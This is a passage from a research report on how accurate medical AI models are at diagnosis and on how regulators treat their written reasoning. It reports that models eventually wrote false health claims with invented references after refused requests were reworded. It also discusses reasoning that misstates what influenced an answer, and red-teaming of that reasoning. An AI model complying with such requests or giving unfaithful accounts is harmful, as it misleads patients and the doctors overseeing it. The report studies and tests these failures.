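| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 60, 63 and 58 | 42, 40 and 33 | 26.5, 33.8 and 36.8 |
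| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The third row groups three models because the paper's text and table conflict about which drop belongs to which model.

The two reasoning models, R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. All six models had the same instruction to write out their steps, so writing steps was not enough to prevent larger drops in the other four. Reasoning training may explain the smaller drops, but R1 and o3-mini differ from the other models in other ways too, and the team did not grade the written reasoning. R1's drop was a net loss of six questions, which is statistically significant on an exact test only if none of its answers changed from wrong to right.

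Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. The question format could explain some of the effect, because a model that has seen thousands of exam questions has learned that one of the specific options is nearly always right. Medical students may have learned the same thing, but no people took the altered test for comparison. Assuming that a listed option is right would still be a problem in a clinic, where the right diagnosis may not be on the list.

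Error rates also seem to depend on how a model can reject the options. R1 chose a wrong option on 16% of these altered questions. When Handler and colleagues removed the right option and merely allowed models to decline, R1 chose a wrong one 78% of the time. The two teams used different questions and prompts, so the comparison is rough.

### Published cases

Case reports don't provide a list of answers to choose from. In April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues published a study in *Science* that compared o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, with physicians. The model was right on 78% of complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026).

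This figure is easy to misread. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that an earlier version of the study gave the model the whole case at once and asked for a list of likely diagnoses. A doctor given such a list still has to choose from it, and rarely starts with a summary by someone who already knows which findings mattered.

In the study, o1-preview matched or outperformed the older GPT-4, but this is only weak evidence that written reasoning helped, because the two models differ in many other ways.

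Andrew Parsons, the University of Virginia physician who wrote the article in The Conversation, argues that diagnosis is only half of a doctor's job and that the other half is deciding what to do, which often has no single right answer. R1's results on case reports fit this view, since it got about 90% of the diagnoses right but matched only 30.5% of the treatment plans. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* also cites a large study of real emergency visits in which models did less well at recommending care than their exam scores would suggest.

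### Microsoft's simulated workups

Nori and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a test in which the model has to find the information itself. They converted 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated workups, which go as follows:

1. A doctor or an AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil that antimicrobial drugs have not helped.
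2. The doctor or system asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the published case doesn't include a result, the gatekeeper makes up one that fits.
4. A second language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would hardly change.

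The team checked both models. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that revealed the diagnosis. They also regraded 112 diagnoses, half from the AI system and half from doctors. They disagreed with the model grader on only five, and in four of those they thought its grade was too strict.

In Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), one language model plays five doctors who debate in writing before each action. One doctor ranks the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the fifth checks the group's work for consistency.

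The peer-reviewed version of the MAI-DxO study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases correctly, while physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them.

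### The conditions for the physicians

The comparison depends heavily on what the physicians were allowed to do. In the 2025 preprint, 21 doctors from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years of experience took part. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Microsoft barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, partly because the original cases are online. There was no time limit, but Microsoft asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. They got 20% of the cases right, and the best doctor got 41%.

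Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in the BMJ blog post *AI vs doctors* that these conditions removed much of real practice, including access to textbooks. The *Science* version partly addresses this objection. References raised the physicians' score by 14 points, which closed about a quarter of the 61-point gap.

The comparison still did not include specialists. A primary care doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, so the doctor's low score on such cases doesn't mean the patient would have gone undiagnosed. The study shows that the system outperforms a generalist working alone on cases that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist.

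The *Science* version also added more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, a lead of 33 points. On the complex cases, its lead was 47 points when the physicians had references. The added cases address a weakness that Nori and colleagues had acknowledged in the journal's complex cases. None of those patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so the cases couldn't show how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there.

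Memorisation is harder to rule out in the newer version. For the preprint, the team held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which the journal had published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the rest. In the 2026 tests, the best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家. These models are newer, so their training data may include some of the cases, which date from 2017 to 2025.

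### Did the written debate help?

Most of the system's lead over the physicians came from the underlying model. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 got 78.6% of the cases right without the panel of five doctors and 81.9% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The panel reduced the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Weaker models gained more accuracy with the panel, and the average gain across models was 11 points. IT之家 reports that, according to data in the *Science* paper, much of the improvement likewise came from stronger base models.

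One case shows how the debate might help. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the model raised the possibility in the first round that the patient had been exposed to a toxin in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and the model reached the right diagnosis for $795.

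The researchers chose this example from cases where the two versions disagreed, so it doesn't show how often the debate helps. The 11-point average is better evidence, but the panel version also gave the model different instructions, a different strategy for ordering tests and more text to write, so the gain may not come from the debate itself. Researchers could test whether the debate drives the diagnosis by deleting an objection from the doctor who argues against the leading diagnosis and checking whether the panel orders a different test. The study also doesn't show whether reading the debate would help a doctor, because the physicians in the comparison worked without the system.

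### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview data from the charts of 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department, according to M3 Global Research. They graded the model's diagnoses at three points between triage and hospital admission, according to The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

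If both percentages refer to all 76 patients, the model's 12-point advantage amounts to about nine patients. In a sample this small, the true advantage could be much larger or smaller.

Charts from an emergency department are closer to practice than published cases, because doctors write them before anyone knows the diagnosis. But in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, noted that the model's task was to give a second opinion on a written record, "not real-time decision-making or patient management". Someone had already examined the patient, chosen which questions to ask and written down the answers. In the angioedema case, the chart might record that the man has no hives because a nurse thought to check.

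### Admission notes from ten Chinese hospitals

More than 820 hospitals in China had deployed DeepSeek's models by May 2025, according to a count cited by Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*. Yang and colleagues tested R1 and six other models or versions on inpatient records from January 2025, which were too recent to have been in the models' training data.

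Ten hospitals in seven provinces each submitted 20 records. The researchers chose 50 of these to cover 14 specialties and translated them into English. For the diagnosis task, each model read the doctor's admission note with the diagnosis removed. The researchers excluded three notes with ambiguous information, which left 47. Two specialists graded each answer without knowing which model had written it.

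The table shows how often the diagnosis was fully correct.

| Where the researchers used the models | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 28 of 47 (60%) | R1: 30 of 47 (64%) |
| Microsoft Copilot | GPT-4o: 21 (45%) | GPT-4o with reasoning: 30 (64%) |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o: 25 (53%) | o3-mini: 26 (55%) |

The reasoning models did slightly better in each pair, but the differences among the seven models were not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Another reasoning model, o3-mini-high, did not beat its ordinary counterpart. With 47 patients, the 95% confidence interval for R1's 64% runs from about 50% to 76%. The researchers entered all the questions in February and March 2025, so the results don't show how newer models would do.

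Yang and colleagues contrast the 64% with the 89% to 95% that earlier studies reported for GPT-4 on standardised tests. They attribute the gap to messier records and the lack of answer options. The marking also accounts for much of the gap, because an answer to an exam question with one right option can't be partly right. Across all the models, about 41% of the diagnoses earned partial credit, most often because the model had left out one of the patient's conditions. For example, a model lost a point for diagnosing acute heart failure without adding that the patient also had high blood pressure. Even the worst model was completely wrong for only three patients, so R1 was at least partly right for 44 or more of the 47.

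Partial credit also covers serious mistakes, though, such as mistaking acute hives for anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction that needs different treatment.

The study graded the model against the diagnosis on admission, which two specialists had checked using only the admission note. A model that correctly guessed what the doctors discovered a week later could therefore lose marks. The 64% measures how often the model agreed with specialists who read the same note, not how often it was right about the patient's disease.

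The prompt asked for supporting evidence and reasoning, but the specialists scored only the diagnosis. They attributed all the completely wrong answers to faulty inference, not to misread or invented facts. In one, a model diagnosed a pregnancy outside the womb when the patient had had a missed miscarriage. The study did not test whether the stated reasoning produced the answers.

### Reading records and refusing false claims

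The models did better at answering questions about discharge summaries. R1 answered 97.7% of questions correctly when it only had to extract facts, 83.5% when it had to summarise and 85% when it had to draw a conclusion. On questions that required a conclusion, GPT-4o scored 66% in ChatGPT and 58% in Copilot. Some of the errors would matter on a ward. Models left out a blood pressure of 160/100, treated a normal heart rate of 95 as abnormal, and said that uncomplicated pneumonia needed emergency treatment.

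Yang and colleagues also tested the models' safeguards by asking them to write false or misleading health claims with references. If a model refused, they reworded the request. R1 eventually complied in 49 of 50 cases and V3 in all 50. GPT-4o with reasoning, used through Copilot, refused most often but still complied in 35. Of the 600 references the seven models supplied, 56% did not exist.

This was a test of deliberate misuse, so the figures don't show how often a doctor asking an honest question would get false information. Some of the claims, such as that coffee is bad for the heart, were also debatable. But the invented references matter in ordinary use too, because readers can't check a model's reasoning against sources that don't exist.

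The replies also show that the ability to build an argument can help a model reject a false premise or make the premise more convincing. Asked to support the claim that hard water causes kidney stones, R1 challenged it, while V3 went along with it. V3 wrote that one or two cups of coffee a day are safe for most people, but R1 argued in detail that caffeine strains the heart and advised against regular use.

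### Doctors working with a model

A hospital would normally give a model's output to a doctor, so the model's score alone is a poor predictor of the care patients would get. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% of those with only conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

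The trial did not measure why, but Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck with their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to fix this by changing how doctors and the model work together. They used the same written cases and gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for collaborating. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and briefly critiqued each diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see the model's analysis either before or after giving their own.

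| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Model's analysis after the doctor's | 82% |
| Model's analysis before the doctor's | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

These results are more encouraging, but the trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the model's analysis second. Some of their improvement to 82% could come from looking at the case again. The researchers randomised doctors to see the model's analysis first or second, and the two groups did not differ significantly overall.

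The doctors in this trial saw reasoning, because the model explained its own diagnoses and criticised theirs. The trial can't show that this text caused the improvement, because no group saw the model's diagnoses without it. The experiments on explanations and wrong advice suggest that the text could also have made doctors more willing to accept errors. When doctors saw the model's analysis after doing their own, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

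The model's opinion was also less independent than the design intended. In a sample of 58 cases, the researchers checked whether the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first and in 3% when the model had. The doctor's answer seems to have influenced the model's, so a doctor who takes agreement as confirmation may be seeing her own opinion repeated. A hospital could avoid this by running the model on the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and showing her the result only after she has answered.

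### Prospective studies and patient outcomes

Randomising doctors makes a comparison fairer, but both trials used written cases instead of patients in care. A prospective study follows patients as they arrive, so the model has to work with incomplete histories and late test results. Microsoft plans such a study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, EconoTimes reports. Patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. Microsoft has not given a start date.

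The study could show whether the system stays accurate with real patients, who may forget to mention a drug or describe a symptom badly. But as described, it compares only assessments, and more accurate assessments don't always improve patients' health. The doctor may already have made the same diagnosis, the disease may have no good treatment, or the extra tests may do harm.

To measure the effect on health, researchers have to randomise patients, or the clinics that treat them, to care with or without the model. Researchers have already run such a trial on a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care. But a trial needs a very large number of patients to detect a change in rare harms. Suppose 1% of patients suffer serious harm from a diagnostic error and a model would reduce this to 0.8%. A trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of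 detecting the difference.

Even a successful trial of this kind would not show whether the reasoning text had helped unless it included a third group whose doctors received the same answers without the reasoning. The two AI groups would probably differ less from each other than from the group receiving ordinary care, so the trial would have to be even larger.

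## What safety frameworks and regulators ask of a model's reasoning

The main rules and guidelines for medical AI don't require developers to show that a model's written reasoning is faithful. Some call for an explanation that a doctor or patient can understand, and others for evidence that the product works.

| Framework | Explanation of the output | Proof that it is faithful | Evidence of performance |
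|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision-support software | Yes, one that a professional can review | No | A description of validation (recommended) |
| US discussion paper on generative AI devices | Not as a separate test | No | Yes, but not yet policy |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, for users and some affected people | No | Yes |
| World Health Organization guidance | Yes, as a principle | No | Yes, including audits |
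| TRIPOD-LLM and DECIDE-AI | No | No | Rules for reporting it |
| Utah's prescribing pilot | Not in the review stages | No | Physicians review decisions |

### The US exemption for software that doctors can check

Software can be a medical device under US law, and its maker may then need clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some clinical decision support software, which helps professionals make decisions about patients. The US device regulator, the FDA (Food and Drug Administration), published its current interpretation of the exemption in January 2026. The interpretation isn't binding, but the law's four conditions are. Exempt software must:

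1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace;
2. work with medical information, such as symptoms, lab results and guidelines;
3. support or give recommendations to a health care professional;
4. aim to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

These conditions rule out a model that reads chest X-rays and a chatbot that advises patients. A model that gives doctors a list of possible diagnoses from symptoms and lab values could qualify. The FDA normally treats a single specific diagnosis as a directive, which fails the third condition. But it does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

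The fourth condition gives developers a strong reason to display reasoning, because a product that doctors can check may avoid device rules altogether.

### Could a chain of thought meet the fourth condition?

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) records a March 2026 town hall at which an official said that a function based on a large language model "may meet" the condition if it sufficiently enables independent review. None of the examples in the guidance involves a language model. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the topics that the guidance does not address, although FDA mentions AI techniques in passing.

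FDA recommends showing the professional relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected in the data. It adds that professionals are helped to understand a recommendation by seeing how the logic was applied to the patient, for instance how the patient's data match the criteria in a guideline. A chain of thought can do this well. In the apixaban case, where a model justified a reduced dose by the woman's age and weight, a chain of thought could list the label's three criteria, compare each with the chart and note that the creatinine result is missing.

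FDA also recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The developer has to write this account, because a model has no reliable record of its own training or test results to include in its chain of thought. A company that builds on R1 would struggle to describe the training data, which DeepSeek kept private. Developers may use other approaches, but only if these also allow independent review.

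FDA also recommends identifying sources, for example by giving the date or version of a guideline. A doctor can check an answer about apixaban more easily if the product retrieves the current label and links to it than if the model recites the label from memory and she has to find it herself.

A raw reasoning trace could also be too long. To avoid information overload, the FDA recommends putting the most decision-relevant information first and making more detail available. A short response with a link to the full trace would fit that advice better than thousands of characters of R1's reasoning. But responses often omit what influenced the answer, so the doctor might have to open the trace to find it.

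FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A model that advises on the man with the swollen tongue would therefore probably remain a device, however good its reasoning. Covington points out that the boundary is unclear. At the town hall, the FDA official said that software predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours fails the condition, but that some other software predicting harm within 24 hours might meet it.

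### Does the "basis" have to be the real one?

The law doesn't specify whether the "basis" for a recommendation means the medical grounds for it or what actually produced it. If it means the medical grounds, an unfaithful chain of thought can qualify as long as a doctor can check those grounds. Most of FDA's recommendations fit this reading, since they concern sources, inputs and data that a professional can examine.

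One of FDA's examples fits the stricter reading better. In it, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails the fourth condition, partly because the doctor has no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". If the apixaban model copied its dose from an old discharge letter and then justified it with the woman's age and weight, the doctor would see two variables that had not influenced the recommendation. On the stricter reading, the model should fail too, but FDA recommends no test that would reveal the problem.

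FDA says that developers may need usability testing to find out whether a product meets the condition. At the town hall, the official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what that testing should involve. A useful test would give clinicians a mix of right and wrong recommendations and count how many wrong ones they reject. A chain of thought might not do well on such a test, since reading one did not clearly help radiologists catch errors in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

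A chain of thought could therefore help a product qualify for the exemption if the product gives professionals non-urgent advice based on text, and if the developer adds sources and validation results. But the exemption depends on whether the software is meant to enable a review. Showing this is easier than showing that busy doctors will carry out the review.

### What FDA may ask of generative AI devices

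Software that fails any of the four conditions is a device, unless another exemption covers it. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA's web page introducing the paper, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that FDA received more than 500 comments.

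The approach in the FDA's discussion paper resembles the way medicine evaluates a doctor, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared. Developers would first test the product on up to ten areas of competence, chosen according to its use and risk. They would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using anything from old patient records to a prospective study.

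Several of the ten areas cover problems related to faithful reasoning, including false confidence, premature closure, automation bias and answers that change when a question is reworded, but none covers faithful reasoning itself. A model could therefore do well on all ten and still misdescribe how it reached its answers. The approach is close to the one Ghassemi and her co-authors favoured.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the underlying model alone. This matters because a company can build its product on another company's model and show doctors only a summary of that model's reasoning. The discussion paper also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give FDA confidential information about their models. According to Innolitics, this could include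 training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. Results from faithfulness tests would also fit, but Innolitics does not list them.

UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, largely avoids the problem. Innolitics describes it as a conversational system with a deterministic protocol inside. If fixed rules determine the decision, the company can print them, and a doctor can check exactly how they led to the result. This design works only where experts can write adequate rules in advance, which is easier for adjusting a dose than for diagnosing an unusual illness.

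*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for these devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The exemption for decision-support software instead relies on doctors to catch errors.

### The EU AI Act

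The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include much diagnostic software. Three of its articles bear most directly on explanations:

- Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it.
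- Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

Articles 13 and 14 don't mention chains of thought or set a test of faithfulness. A regulator could still argue that a doctor can't interpret an output correctly if the provider presents a made-up justification as the reason for it. The Act separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, so an explanation can't replace evidence of performance.

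The right in Article 86 covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including emergency patient triage and public bodies' decisions about who is eligible for health care services. A patient whom a triage system ranked as non-urgent might therefore have the right. The article does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so it would not give the right to a patient whose doctor followed a diagnostic device's output.

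The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital could probably comply by explaining that a nurse combined the system's urgency rating with her own examination. It might not have to show how the model arrived at the rating.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). VinciWorks' *EU gives final green light to Omnibus AI reforms in regulatory shake-up* reports that AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. EU medical device law still requires clinical evidence.

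The delay's effect on Article 86 is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which contain Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in another chapter but depends on the high-risk classification in the delayed sections. It may therefore have little practical effect before December 2027, although a patient's lawyer could argue otherwise.

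The delay does not apply to the transparency duties of providers whose systems interact directly with people, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These providers must make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, which is useful to know but reveals nothing about the system's reasoning.

### Global guidance and reporting standards

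The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance in 2024 on large multimodal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance builds on six principles, one of which is transparency, explainability and intelligibility. WHO warns of automation bias and recommends that independent auditors assess models after release if they are used on a large scale. The guidance is advice to governments, companies and health services, and includes no test for whether an explanation is faithful.

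Reporting standards list what researchers should include in a paper. TRIPOD-LLM (Gallifant et al., 2025) covers studies of language models in health care, and its checklist includes details such as the model's version. DECIDE-AI (Vasey et al., 2022) covers the first small studies of AI decision support in live clinical use. Its checklist includes how often users agreed with the system and why they departed from its advice. This information helps readers judge automation bias, especially if researchers report it separately for right and wrong advice.

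Neither checklist sets a pass mark. A team could follow both and still call a chain of thought an explanation without testing it. Barez and colleagues' reporting proposals would fill this gap.

### What safety studies measure

Researchers have seldom measured explanations. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026) reviewed 247 studies and sorted their measurements using Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. Of these studies, 143 measured accuracy, 15 explainability, 11 verifiability, two privacy and none security.

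Even the 15 may provide little evidence of faithfulness. The reviewers counted a measurement as explainability if it used terms such as "readability", "understandability" or "clarity". A smooth, simple account of a model's decision could score well on all of these even if it were entirely false. The average explainability score of 0.69 out of 1 is therefore closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

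A language model, GPT-5 mini, helped to sort the review's measurements, and the team checked its work for internal consistency but did not compare it with human judgements. The team ran its search on 15 January 2025, days before DeepSeek released R1, so the review missed nearly all the research on open reasoning traces. Few faithfulness studies have appeared since then. Jiang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, identified only one clinical study that tested faithfulness by removing possible causes of an answer, and it used multiple-choice questions.

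Sorin and colleagues proposed in November 2025 that safety testers should red-team a medical model's reasoning as well as its answers. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail. A tester who checked only the answers would pass the model that attributed the swollen tongue to lisinopril. A tester who also probed the reasoning might ask how the drug causes swelling, find the histamine error and then try a case in which that error leads to the wrong treatment. She could also add the daughter's remark about amlodipine and check whether it changes the model's answer without appearing in the reasoning.

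This kind of testing can expose false steps and hidden influences that an exam score misses. But finding no failure is weak evidence of safety, because the testers may not have tried the right attack.

### Utah's staged review

A pilot in Utah shows what a framework looks like when it relies on checking decisions. In October 2026 the state let an AI from the company Nolla Health begin issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physician oversight loosens in stages:

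1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With none in 500, that limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the patients are typical and that the physician notices every serious error. The second assumption is doubtful because of automation bias.

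Weekly sampling detects new problems more slowly. If an update raises the model's error rate to 1% and the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, she has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one error each week. On average, she would take five or six weeks to find the first.

These stages would work the same way if the AI displayed no reasoning. Doing without it is defensible for acne creams, where mistakes are usually mild and a physician can judge the prescription from the patient's details. It would be harder to defend for chest pain, where an error could kill the patient before a later review catches it. The pilot could test whether reasoning helps by having physicians review some prescriptions with the AI's explanation and others without it.

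### What a hospital could request today

A hospital doesn't have to wait for a regulator to require evidence of faithfulness. It can ask a vendor for the following before it signs a contract:

1. **What the clinician sees.** The vendor should state whether the displayed text is the full trace, a summary by another model or a justification in the response. Each test should use that same text.
2. **Misleading-record tests.** The vendor adds a wrong diagnosis or a colleague's guess to realistic notes. It then reports how often the answer changes and how many of the changed answers disclose the cause.
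3. **Edits to the reasoning.** The vendor replaces a whole line of argument with a false one and has the model continue. It compares the results with plain reruns and harmless edits.
4. **Demographic swaps.** The vendor changes details that should not matter, such as income, and reports changes in both the answers and the stated reasons, again alongside plain reruns.
5. **Expert grading of the steps.** Clinicians grade reasoning behind right answers as well as wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues recommend safety caps, so that good marks elsewhere can't make up for missing a critical step.
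6. **A test with clinicians.** Doctors judge the same answers with and without the reasoning, and the vendor reports how many wrong answers they accept and how many right ones they reject.

The hospital can run the misleading-record test and the demographic swaps itself, because it only needs to change the input and read the output. Editing the reasoning trace requires more access. If the provider won't give the hospital that access, the hospital has to ask the provider to run the test or hire an outside evaluator that the provider will give access to.

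Suppose a hospital adds a wrong diagnosis to 300 of its own past cases, and the model switches to it in 120. If only 20 of those 120 responses mention the added diagnosis, the disclosure rate is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 24%. Even a test this small is precise enough to show that doctors can't rely on the response to reveal this kind of influence. The hospital should also ask how the vendor counted disclosure, since the rate depends heavily on the scoring method.

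No accepted pass mark exists for any of these tests, so a hospital has to set its own based on how it will use the model's reasoning. If doctors will use the reasoning only to look up facts, correct steps and the clinician test matter most. If the hospital plans to use it to investigate errors or audit for bias, it also needs good results on the edit, misleading-record and swap tests. The contract should require the vendor to announce changes to the underlying model and repeat the tests after each change.
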